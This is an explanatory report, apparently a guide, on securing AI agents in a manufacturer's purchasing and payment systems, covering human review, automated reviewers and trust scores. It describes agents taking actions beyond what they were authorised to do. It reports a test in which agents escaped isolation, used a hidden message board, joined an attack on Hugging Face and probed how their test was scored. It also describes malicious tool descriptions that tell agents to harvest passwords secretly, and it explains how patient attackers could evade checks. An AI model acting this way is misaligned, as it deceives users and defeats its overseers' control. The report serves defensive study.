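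Fatigue also leads people to turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), about how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

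### A queue of 2,000 requests

Suppose the manufacturer's agents make 2,000 requests a day and the system sends 5 percent of them to a person. If each takes three minutes to review, the work adds up to:

2,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 300 minutes, or five hours

One person could review all 100 requests, but Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5 percent of dangerous commands by their 50th prompt, and half the queue would come after that point. Four reviewers with 25 requests each would stay below 50 prompts and need 75 minutes apiece. Each percentage point added to the escalation rate adds an hour of work.

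Three minutes is also much longer than people took in the experiments. With the best screen, participants took 33 seconds per request, and they still approved a quarter of the unsafe ones. At that pace, the whole queue would take 55 minutes. Checking an invoice against two other records could easily take three minutes.

If one of the 100 daily requests is bad, reviewers see 20 bad requests in a month of 20 working days. They would stop about 3 at the detection rate of Anthropic's testers and about 15 at the rate Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen. Neither rate comes from purchasing staff, but the difference shows how much detection depends on the conditions of review.

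### Fewer prompts and batches

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to stop asking reviewers about things that code can decide. For example, the payment tool can refuse a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier file, and a similar rule can allow a request for last month's orders. If such rules cut escalations from 5 to 2 percent, the daily review falls from five hours to two.

Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan let one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked about every action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

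Yan's study can't explain why this group approved more, and some of the group joined after random assignment ended. Still, it suggests that a company should not leave all the rules to individual users. The finance department can set one firm limit for everybody.

Anthropic's figures give some indirect support for batching, which means reviewing related actions together. Its users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People may read a plan more carefully because it shows the combined effect of the steps. They may also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

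The manufacturer could have finance approve one daily list of 30 payments, with new recipients and unusual amounts at the top. The approval should cover that exact list, so that adding or changing a payment invalidates the approval. A reviewer can miss a bad payment in a long list, so a large or unusual payment should still get its own review.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. The reviewer's performance didn't decline during long sessions.

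An independent test produced much less favourable results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. During ordinary software operations, the reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the agents' actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised.

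The two tests measure different abilities. The commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous. In the other test, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke only rules that nobody had written down. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for certain tickets, and the agent tried to delete another person's files. The user was supposed to have authority only over their own files but hadn't said so in the request.

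Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the rules stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

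When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Without the rules, stronger reviewing models didn't reliably help. Writing down what an agent may touch therefore seems a better first step than switching to a stronger reviewer. But the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and the added rules were complete and correct, which a real company can't assume of its own rules. The test also didn't include attackers who try to fool the reviewer.

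Some errors remained even when the reviewer understood the rules. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. A reviewer should not be able to excuse a missing authorisation because the damage looks small.

Anthropic found a related problem in an earlier version of its own reviewer. The reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, usually because it treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. The reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, which would be about eight a day for the manufacturer if its requests were similar.

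Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For the manufacturer, an automated reviewer could handle routine requests and add warnings to the rest, but its approval should not replace a signature the payment tool requires. A person in finance may also know about a dispute with the supplier that no document mentions.

### Delayed execution

A company can also delay an action for a fixed time so that somebody can cancel it. If nobody does, the action goes ahead. The joint guidance has one related measure, the quarantine for log deletions, but there the action waits until a person approves it. None of the studies here measured how many mistakes a delay catches.

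Delays suit actions that are moderately important and not urgent. The purchasing system might hold a change of delivery date for two hours and notify the production planner. If the planner is in a meeting and misses the notification, the change goes through, but the planner can still ask the supplier to reverse it.

The tool should release the EUR 40,000 payment only after finance has signed the approval, not merely because nobody has objected. The payment agent can schedule the transfer for the next morning, which gives finance another chance to stop a payment it approved by mistake, for example if the warehouse finds overnight that 20 of the housings are cracked.

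## When a trusted agent may skip checks

Delaying a EUR 40,000 payment overnight does the manufacturer almost no harm, but delaying all 2,000 of its agents' daily requests that long would halt purchasing. Somebody will eventually propose letting agents with a good record skip some checks. This would save money, but it would also make those agents the best ones for an attacker to take over.

### What checks cost

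Checks take staff time and computing, and they make agents wait. In auto mode, with its automated reviewer switched on, Anthropic's coding agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to the company's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Anthropic sells the product, and the busiest programmers may have been first to switch, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference.

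Strict checks also block legitimate work. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that removes an agent from a team after a single failed check. The team's completion rate on harmless coding tasks fell from 85.4 to 66.5 percent, and the policy flagged 15.3 percent of harmless tasks as malicious.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured what happens when agents decide for themselves how much to check. Four agents play a series of escape games in which each knows one part of a four-part password. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check another agent's part. An agent can then volunteer the full password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, a random agent dies. Three of the agents run on the model being tested, and the fourth follows a script, so Chen can control how reliable it is. The table compares each model with a version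 of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, partner always reliable | Coins kept per agent, partner always reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 0.86 |

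Four of the models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking and did worst in every scenario, including those where the partner sometimes failed. In those scenarios, 99 percent of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered.

Chen concludes that requiring as much checking as possible is not a safety policy. That is right for this game, where hesitating kills agents, but a late payment for pump housings has much milder consequences. The scripted partner also made mistakes without trying to exploit anyone's trust. And GPT-5.4 mini checked little from the start, so it kept more coins than either Claude model even though its checking fell less. The game therefore shows that unnecessary checks hurt an agent's results, but not that a good record makes it safe to drop them.

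### Why attackers want the trusted agent

Suppose the purchasing agent can order up to EUR 500 of supplies without approval, while the payment agent, after two years without an error, can send up to EUR 50,000. Both run on the same model and read the same kinds of documents, so they may be about equally hard to fool, but an attacker could gain up to a hundred times as much by fooling the payment agent.

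Removing a check can lower the authority cut. If the payment tool accepts a trusted agent's word in place of a second manager's signature, the cut falls from two to one. The receiving agents are unlikely to make up for the missing check, since many models already obey other agents more readily than users.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *MASDRIFT*, tried to measure this conflict in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox" is the claim that more trust between agents improves their cooperation but also leads them to disclose and authorise too much.

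Xu and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition or in a Mars colony. In each, a custodian agent holds something sensitive, such as the password to a gold warehouse, and a seeker agent wants its help. The custodian has one of three trust levels, from 0.1 ("You don't trust Jay at all") to 0.9 ("You trust Jay very much"). The over-exposure rate is meant to be the share of conversations in which the custodian discloses more than the task requires. The researchers ran 1,488 conversations. They tested four models in the agent framework AgentScope, and also tested one of them, DeepSeek, in two other frameworks.

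| Model and framework | Over-exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The averages rise with trust in every row, although some individual scenarios show the opposite. The framework also matters, since DeepSeek at low trust in AutoGen disclosed almost as much as it did at medium trust in AgentScope. Emergencies and requests outside the custodian's normal job led to more over-exposure (0.41) than impersonation attempts (0.20), probably because an impersonator is easier to recognise as a threat.

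Xu and colleagues then tested two defences. The first splits the secret among several custodians, so that a set number of them must contribute before anyone can reconstruct it. The second adds a guardian agent, which coaches the custodian in rules against fraud and checks its replies before they go out.

| Model and defence | Over-exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
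| DeepSeek, split secret | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secret | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Both defences reduced over-exposure at high trust, by 20 to 49 percent. But keeping trust low worked better than either, since over-exposure was only 0.12 and 0.05 at the lowest trust level with no defence. Splitting the secret increased over-exposure at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages between custodians, which count as slight exposure under their strict measure.

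### What the paradox experiment measured

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paradox. Xu and colleagues used the trust level to set how strictly the custodian refuses, verifies and anonymises, and how much detail it adds. High trust therefore loosened the disclosure rules by design, so more disclosure was to be expected. To isolate the effect of trust, the experiment would have to keep the rules fixed and change only what the custodian knows about the seeker.

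The claim that trust improves cooperation has even less support. Xu and colleagues report that Llama's task success was 0.05 and 0.22 at the lower trust levels and rose to 0.71 at high trust. Those figures are the same as Llama's over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for task success plots over-exposure. They don't define a separate measure of success. In many scenarios the seeker's goal is to get the secret, so the same sentence could count as both a success and a leak. In one scenario, the warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the password to rescue the gold, and it is debatable whether telling them is a mistake.

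The sample is also small. It covers 19 scenarios, three trust levels and six pairings of model and framework, with only about four conversations for each combination.

The experiment shows that a few words about trust, together with looser rules, can make a model much less discreet. This is another reason to keep trust labels out of prompts. A company that wants to relax a check for an agent should change that one check in code.

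### When a check pays for itself

Since the experiment doesn't measure what trust gains, a company has to weigh the costs and benefits of each check itself. A check is worth running if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the request comes from a compromised agent and is harmful, d is the share of harmful requests the check detects, L is the loss the check would prevent by detecting one, and c is the cost of the check.

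Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the check detects 90 percent of those. For the EUR 40,000 payment, the check is worth

0.0001 × 0.9 × EUR 40,000 = EUR 3.60

Checking an order for a EUR 20 box of screws is worth EUR 0.0018. If an employee costs EUR 40 an hour, a three-minute review costs EUR 2, so it pays for itself only when the possible loss is more than about EUR 22,000. Checking a signature in code takes milliseconds and costs so little that it can pay for itself even on small orders.

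A review's value depends as much on its detection rate as on the amount at stake. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing the EUR 40,000 payment is worth EUR 0.54, which no longer covers the cost of the review. Improving the review is better than dropping it, because dropping it would leave the payment with no human check.

The cost of false alarms belongs in c. If wrongly holding up a payment costs EUR 10, a check that stops 15.3 percent of harmless requests adds an average of EUR 1.53 to the cost of each harmless request. Li and colleagues report a rate of 2.2 percent for their system, which would add EUR 0.22. Both rates come from coding tasks, so a finance department would have to measure its own.

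The loss, L, should include everything the action makes possible, so for a change to an agent's spending limit, it could be as large as the new limit. It may be impossible to put a sensible price on the loss from a leaked drawing, and export law may require the check anyway.

The least certain input is p, the share of requests that are harmful. If p is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the check on the large payment is worth EUR 36, and reviewing any payment above about EUR 2,200 is worth the cost. An agent's record is an obvious source for estimating p, but it may be unreliable.

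### A good record and a patient attacker

An agent's track record is good evidence about random errors. If an agent has made 30,000 requests, none of them harmful, and someone would have noticed any harm, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of harmful requests is below about 1 in 10,000. This estimate assumes that harm is as likely on one day as another, which may not hold for an attack because the attacker can choose when to act.

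Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It multiplies the prior odds that an agent is compromised by the ratio

P(clean record | compromised) / P(clean record | honest)

Suppose one agent in 10,000 is compromised, and a compromised agent misbehaves in 1 percent of its requests. The chance that a compromised agent makes 500 requests without misbehaving is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. After 500 clean requests, the chance that an agent is compromised therefore falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1.5 million. But if the attacker waits for a large payment, the compromised agent behaves perfectly until then. It is as likely as an honest agent to have a clean record, so the chance of compromise is still 1 in 10,000 after 500 clean requests, or after 50,000.

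The attacker's choice of request also affects the loss. Someone who controls the payment agent will request large payments rather than small ones like the screws, so the average value of past requests is a poor estimate of L. The policy can also change p. Once attackers learn that agents skip the review after 500 clean requests, they have a reason to send 500 clean requests before attacking.

Attackers have already used this approach. One published a software package called postmark-mcp, which let AI agents send email through the email service Postmark. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the company had nothing to do with the package. The attacker built up trust over 15 versions, then in version 1.0.16 added code that secretly sent a copy of each email to an outside server. The security company Koi, which found the code, reports that it was a single line and that developers had been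 recommending the package to their teams.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a more recent case in which the attacker needed much less patience. An MCP server offers to format and summarise text, and works normally for three tool calls. After that, the tool descriptions it sends to the agent contain instructions to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. Within 74 minutes, one account made 23 proposals to add the server to other people's software projects. None of the projects had merged the change when Fogel reviewed them.

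This server would have passed a short trial. The malicious instructions were in its code from the start, so checking for a new version would not have revealed them. Fogel recommends that the agent's software keep a fingerprint of the tool descriptions a person approved and ask for a new approval if they change. Likewise, a track record should count only for the agent that earned it, and should start again if someone replaces the model, edits the instructions or adds a tool. The manufacturer can apply this rule to its own agents, but it may never learn that the supplier has changed the model behind its sales agent.

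Models aren't good at judging a partner's record on their own. Chen had the scripted partner fail twice, either in consecutive games or in games far apart. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its later checks at that partner, compared with 24 percent when the failures were far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. These figures come from only ten runs each, but they suggest that an attacker could avoid suspicion by spacing out harmful requests.

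### Checking at random

Random checking is a compromise between checking everything and trusting the record. The system picks a share q of requests, using a method that the agents can't predict, and checks only those. If a check detects a share d of harmful requests, the chance of missing all n harmful requests is

(1 − q × d)ⁿ

If a system checks 10 percent of requests and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones it checks, each harmful request has a 91 percent chance of getting through. The chance that 20 harmful requests all get through is 0.91²⁰, or about 15 percent.

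| Share of requests checked | Chance of missing 1 harmful request | All of 5 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 62% | 15% |
| 25% | 78% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.001% | practically 0% |

Random checking works against someone who steals a little at a time. When 10 percent of requests are checked, about ten harmful ones get through on average before the first is caught. The manufacturer loses about EUR 200 if each is worth EUR 20, but about EUR 400,000 if each is worth EUR 40,000. An attacker who needs only one large payment has a 91 percent chance of getting it, so the manufacturer should check every payment at or above a set amount and sample only the rest. It also needs a daily limit on the total, because an attacker who knows that every payment of EUR 1,000 or more is checked will send a series of payments for EUR 999.

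The formula assumes that each check has a fresh chance of success. That is too optimistic if the check can't recognise a certain kind of forgery. Suppose it always detects 90 percent of attackers' methods and never detects the other 10 percent. The chance of missing all 20 requests is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.21

That is 21 percent instead of 15. Checking more requests can't reduce it below 10 percent, so it makes sense to vary the kind of check as well as the timing.

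Random checks also let the company keep collecting evidence about an agent whose work it no longer checks in full, which it couldn't do if the agent were exempt from all checks.

### Trust scores

Some systems score an agent on its record and automatically adjust how they treat it. Li and colleagues' DynaTrust does this to catch agents that behave well until something triggers them. A small model screens each instruction that one agent sends another. If the model doesn't rate the instruction as clearly harmless, other agents vote on it, and those with higher scores have more influence. Each result changes the sender's score, and failures count much more than successes. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a clean copy.

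| Set-up | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 85.4% | – |
| Removal after one failure | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These results favour scores over instant removal, because DynaTrust blocked nearly as many attacks and hardly affected the work. DynaTrust used the score to decide when to remove an agent, but it still screened every instruction, however good the sender's record.

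The score also reacted slowly to an agent that mixed attacks with good work. In a 100-turn test with 20 attacks, the score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. DynaTrust removed the agent at turn 69. Slow removal is useful when an agent makes honest mistakes, but an agent that can make large payments could do all its damage by turn 7 if the screening missed the attack.

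Li and colleagues acknowledge that several malicious agents could support one another on a jury, and that the scoring adds delay. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a similar problem with displays that mark a result as verified by an independent agent, because an attacker may control both the agent that produced the result and the one that verified it. A score is only as reliable as the checks it is based on. If the purchasing agent's good score comes mostly from the planning agent's reports, an attacker who controls the planning agent also controls the score.

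### Trust-Gated Capability Control

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) accept the paradox that Xu and colleagues describe and propose a way around it. They try to stop an agent from making up for one weakness with good behaviour elsewhere. Their system keeps five separate scores for each agent: the accuracy of its claims, its cooperation, whether it keeps to its role, its accountability to other agents, and its compliance with the organisation's rules.

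Each score comes from two running totals, a for successes and b for failures. At every check, the system first multiplies both totals by a number γ slightly below 1, so that older results count less. It then adds 1 to a after a success, or a penalty w to b after a failure. The score is a / (a + b).

If an agent passes a share r of its checks, the totals settle where the average addition balances the fading:

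a = γa + r, so a = r / (1 − γ)

b = γb + w(1 − r), so b = w(1 − r) / (1 − γ)

The factor 1 − γ cancels when we divide, which gives the steady score

r / (r + w(1 − r))

With w = 3, an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks (r = 0.9) scores only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and one that passes 30 percent scores about 0.13.

The system then decides what the agent may do:

1. A low score in one area reduces the scores that depend on it. Suppose cooperation scores 0.9 and depends on accuracy with a strength of 0.5. If accuracy falls to 0.2, cooperation counts as 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54.
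2. The system combines the five adjusted scores into an overall score, using an average that the lowest score dominates. With four scores of 0.9, one of 0.2 and equal weights, an ordinary average is 0.76. This one is 0.26 at the setting Nipu and colleagues use (a power mean with exponent p = −6). More extreme settings approach a strict weakest-link rule, in which the lowest score is the overall score.
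3. Each permission, such as sending payments, has a minimum overall score and can also have minimums for particular areas.
4. Permissions are short-lived. The system recalculates them at every step and withdraws any for which the agent no longer qualifies.

Nipu and colleagues prove that the overall score is at most κ = m^(1/p) times the lowest adjusted score, where m is the smallest of the five weights. An attacker's agent that stays perfectly cooperative while its accuracy collapses must therefore eventually lose its important permissions. The proof is correct but offers less protection than it seems to.

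The guarantee weakens as the smallest weight shrinks. This can happen in normal use, because the system shifts weight toward whichever area has recently caused the most harm. The table applies the formula to a permission that requires an overall score of 0.55.

| Smallest weight | κ | Guarantee applies once the lowest score is below | Share of checks passed at that score, with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
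| 0.2 (all equal) | 1.31 | 0.42 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 0.26 | 51% |
| 0.001 | 3.16 | 0.17 | 39% |

If the smallest weight is 0.01, the system is guaranteed to withdraw an agent's permission to skip checks only once the agent fails about half its checks in some area. The system may withdraw it earlier, because a low score also lowers the scores that depend on it. A company can avoid this problem by setting a minimum for every area in step 3, because those minimums don't depend on the weights.

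A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes each score receives an informative signal of the compromise, which a patient attacker doesn't send. If the payment agent is accurate until the day it diverts EUR 40,000, all five scores stay high until the money is gone. Even if the system detects the failure, the paper's settings lower the score only from 0.75 to about 0.72.

The only test was a simulation of one agent, with no language model. The simulated agent passed about 90 percent of its checks until step 80, when its accuracy dropped to 30 percent while its cooperation stayed at 93 percent. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the permission after 3.1 steps on average. The steady score matched the formula to within 0.007, and none of 20,000 random cases violated the basic limits on the overall score. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that a real agent's checks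 would reveal a compromise.

Honest agents may also have lost their permission. Under the update rule, three steps at 30 percent accuracy lower the accuracy score only from 0.75 to about 0.68 on average. For the overall score to fall below 0.55 in 3.1 steps, it must have been only slightly higher while the agent was still honest. A few ordinary mistakes might then have pushed an honest agent below 0.55 too. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

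### Which checks a record may relax

An agent's good record can justify fewer checks for honest mistakes, as long as each mistake is small, somebody will notice it and the company can reverse it. Checks that protect against attackers should stay, because an attacker may wait until the agent has built up a good record. Applying this to the manufacturer gives the following division, which nobody has tested.

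| Check | With a good record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion on the planning agent's stock reports | Check a random sample | The warehouse will notice most errors |
| A person's approval of changes to draft orders | Drop it below a set amount | The purchasing team can undo the change |
| Manual review of small invoices | Check a random sample, with a daily limit on the total | The limit caps the loss |
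| Identity and permission on each request | Keep | It costs almost nothing, and a record doesn't show who is using a credential today |
| Spending limits and tool gates | Keep | They cap the loss when every other check fails |
| Comparison of irreversible actions with the user's request | Keep | One wrong action is enough |
| A person's approval of large payments, and the phone call about new bank details | Keep | A patient attacker is waiting for exactly these |
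| The guard on the restricted network | Keep | Nobody can take back a leaked dimension |
| Logs | Keep | Without them there is no record to rely on |

The row on large payments still applies to an agent with a clean record, even though under the cost rule a review isn't worth EUR 2 if p is low enough. We can't infer from a clean record that p is low, because an attacker may be waiting. Large payments are also rare enough that reviewing them all costs little. If the manufacturer makes ten a day, the reviews cost EUR 20 a day.

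An agent's record should count only for the kind of action that produced it. Two years of correct EUR 20 orders show that the purchasing agent can buy screws, but are very little evidence of how it will handle a EUR 40,000 payment. A good record also should not move a connection to a lower tier. After 500 accurate quotations, the manufacturer might check the sales agent's delivery dates less often, but the connection stays in tier 3 because the supplier still controls that agent.

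## How to contain a trusted agent that has been compromised

The remaining checks limit what an attacker can do with a trusted agent, but they don't remove the attacker. Suppose someone steals the purchasing agent's login credential and starts sending requests in its name. Because the agent has a good two-year record, the payment agent, the supplier and the restricted network still handle its requests as usual.

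### Six steps

1. Notice. A planner sees an order for 300 housings that the production schedule doesn't call for, and phones the agent's named owner.
2. Stop. The owner blocks the agent at the tools, so that the order and payment systems refuse its requests. An instruction to the agent itself is useless if an attacker controls it. Staff also save its memory and logs as evidence.
3. Revoke. The identity provider withdraws the agent's credentials, those of any sub-agents it created, and every password or key it could read.
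4. Trace. Staff list everything the agent read, changed or sent since it was last known to be sound. They use the tools' logs, because the attacker may have written the agent's own reports.
5. Recheck. Everyone who accepted a claim or request from the agent in that period compares it with an independent record. Finance holds the payments that the agent requested, and the supplier holds its orders.
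6. Restore. The team rebuilds the agent from a clean copy with new credentials. Someone with the authority to do so approves its return, and its track record starts again from zero.

The owner should be able to stop the agent on suspicion, without proof. Stopping a purchasing agent by mistake delays some orders for an hour, but leaving a compromised one running lets it keep acting while people look for proof. Lowering a trust score a little after each failure is too slow a way to stop a compromised agent.

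### How long a stolen credential works

Revocation means withdrawing an agent's permissions or credentials so that they stop working. This is often slower than it sounds. Many tools check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a stolen token until it expires, even if the identity provider has already cancelled it. At 20 requests a minute, the attacker can send

20 × 60 = 1,200 requests with a 60-minute credential

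20 × 5 = 100 requests with a five-minute credential

Both figures assume that the attacker steals a fresh credential and can't renew it. If the attacker also has the refresh token, which an agent uses to get new access tokens, the short lifetime hardly matters. At the same rate, the attacker could make 288,000 requests in ten days, so staff have to revoke both kinds of token.

Short credential lifetimes make agents more dependent on the identity provider. An agent with five-minute credentials renews them 288 times a day, compared with 24 for one-hour credentials, and if the identity provider fails, every agent stops within five minutes. For large payments, the tool can instead check with the identity provider each time that the credential is still valid. This delays each payment slightly, but revocation takes effect immediately.

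If each delegation produces a new token, as in Red Hat's design, cancelling the purchasing agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that other agents received from it. The identity provider needs a record of which token led to which so that it can cancel the whole chain.

### Warning another organisation

The manufacturer can cancel its own tokens, but the supplier may still have an open session with the purchasing agent, and the usual login standards include no way to tell the supplier to close it. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, gives the example of a user who is dismissed 40 minutes into a token's one-hour life, which leaves the token valid for another 20 minutes.

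The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes widely used login standards, finalised three specifications for security warnings in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and Risk Information Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to accounts. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* lists compromised credentials and disabled accounts among the RISC events.

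Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the CAEP events for "human or robotic users", so the profile can cover agents. Three of the events matter most here:

| Event | Meaning | Use for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | A particular session has ended | The supplier closes its session with the agent |
| Credential change | Someone created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential | The supplier stops accepting the agent's old certificate |
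| Risk level change | The risk is now low, medium or high | The supplier holds new orders while the manufacturer investigates |

The company that receives the warning decides how to respond. It also has to verify who sent the warning, since anyone who could forge one could shut down the manufacturer's purchasing. The timestamp in a session-revoked event gives the time of the revocation, not of the theft. If the theft happened at 09:00 and the manufacturer revokes the session at 11:00, the supplier can't tell from the timestamp that it should recheck every order since 09:00. The manufacturer has to tell the supplier this in the event's optional reason field or by phone.

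Kolhe (2026) wrote in *AI Security* that connected organisations have "no standard mechanism" for receiving news of a revocation. This was already out of date, because the three specifications had been final for six months. But a published standard helps only if both companies have installed it and agreed on how to identify each agent. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), which sets rules for making different vendors' systems work together, was still a draft in July 2026. Okta, the identity software company where Kolhe works, also concedes that its own product for agents covers only a single trust domain. The manufacturer should therefore exchange emergency phone numbers with the supplier, whatever software they use.

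### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 shows why these steps matter. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records, and Drift held an access token for each connection.

The attackers got into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June, according to the investigation findings in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the account by Google's investigators, reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers exported data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and access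 keys. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*).

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and the attacks on Salesforce data stopped. At first Salesloft believed that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Treating them all as compromised from the start would have been safer, because the attackers had reached the place where Drift kept its tokens.

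Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline:

| Date in August | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential |
| 13–16 | They study the data and count the support cases |
| 17 | They export the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes the connection |
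| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 | Cloudflare widens its response, removes all Salesloft software and replaces other credentials |
| 26–29 | It reconnects outside services one by one with new secrets and stricter controls |

Even a credential that expired after five minutes would have lasted long enough for that export. A limit on how much data one connection can export would have helped more. Narrower permissions might also have helped more, since a website chat agent probably doesn't need to export every support case.

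Revoking the stolen token also did not protect the secrets in the stolen text. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers had apparently pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse, but the attackers had held them for at least six days before Cloudflare heard of the breach. An automatic warning on 20 August would have come too late to prevent the theft, but it would have let Cloudflare start its search three days earlier.

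Each customer had decided to trust Drift, so whoever held Drift's tokens during the breach inherited that trust at hundreds of companies at once. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which accepted tokens that its customers had authorised.

The attackers were people who used stolen tokens and an automated script, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they manipulated Drift's language model. They could have done the same with the tokens of an ordinary calendar app, so the breach is not evidence that AI agents are easy to fool.

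### Connections that are not on the map

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents did the damage without an outside attacker. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.

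METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It warns that its data is missing a small part of the activity and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the rest, so the counts are approximate.

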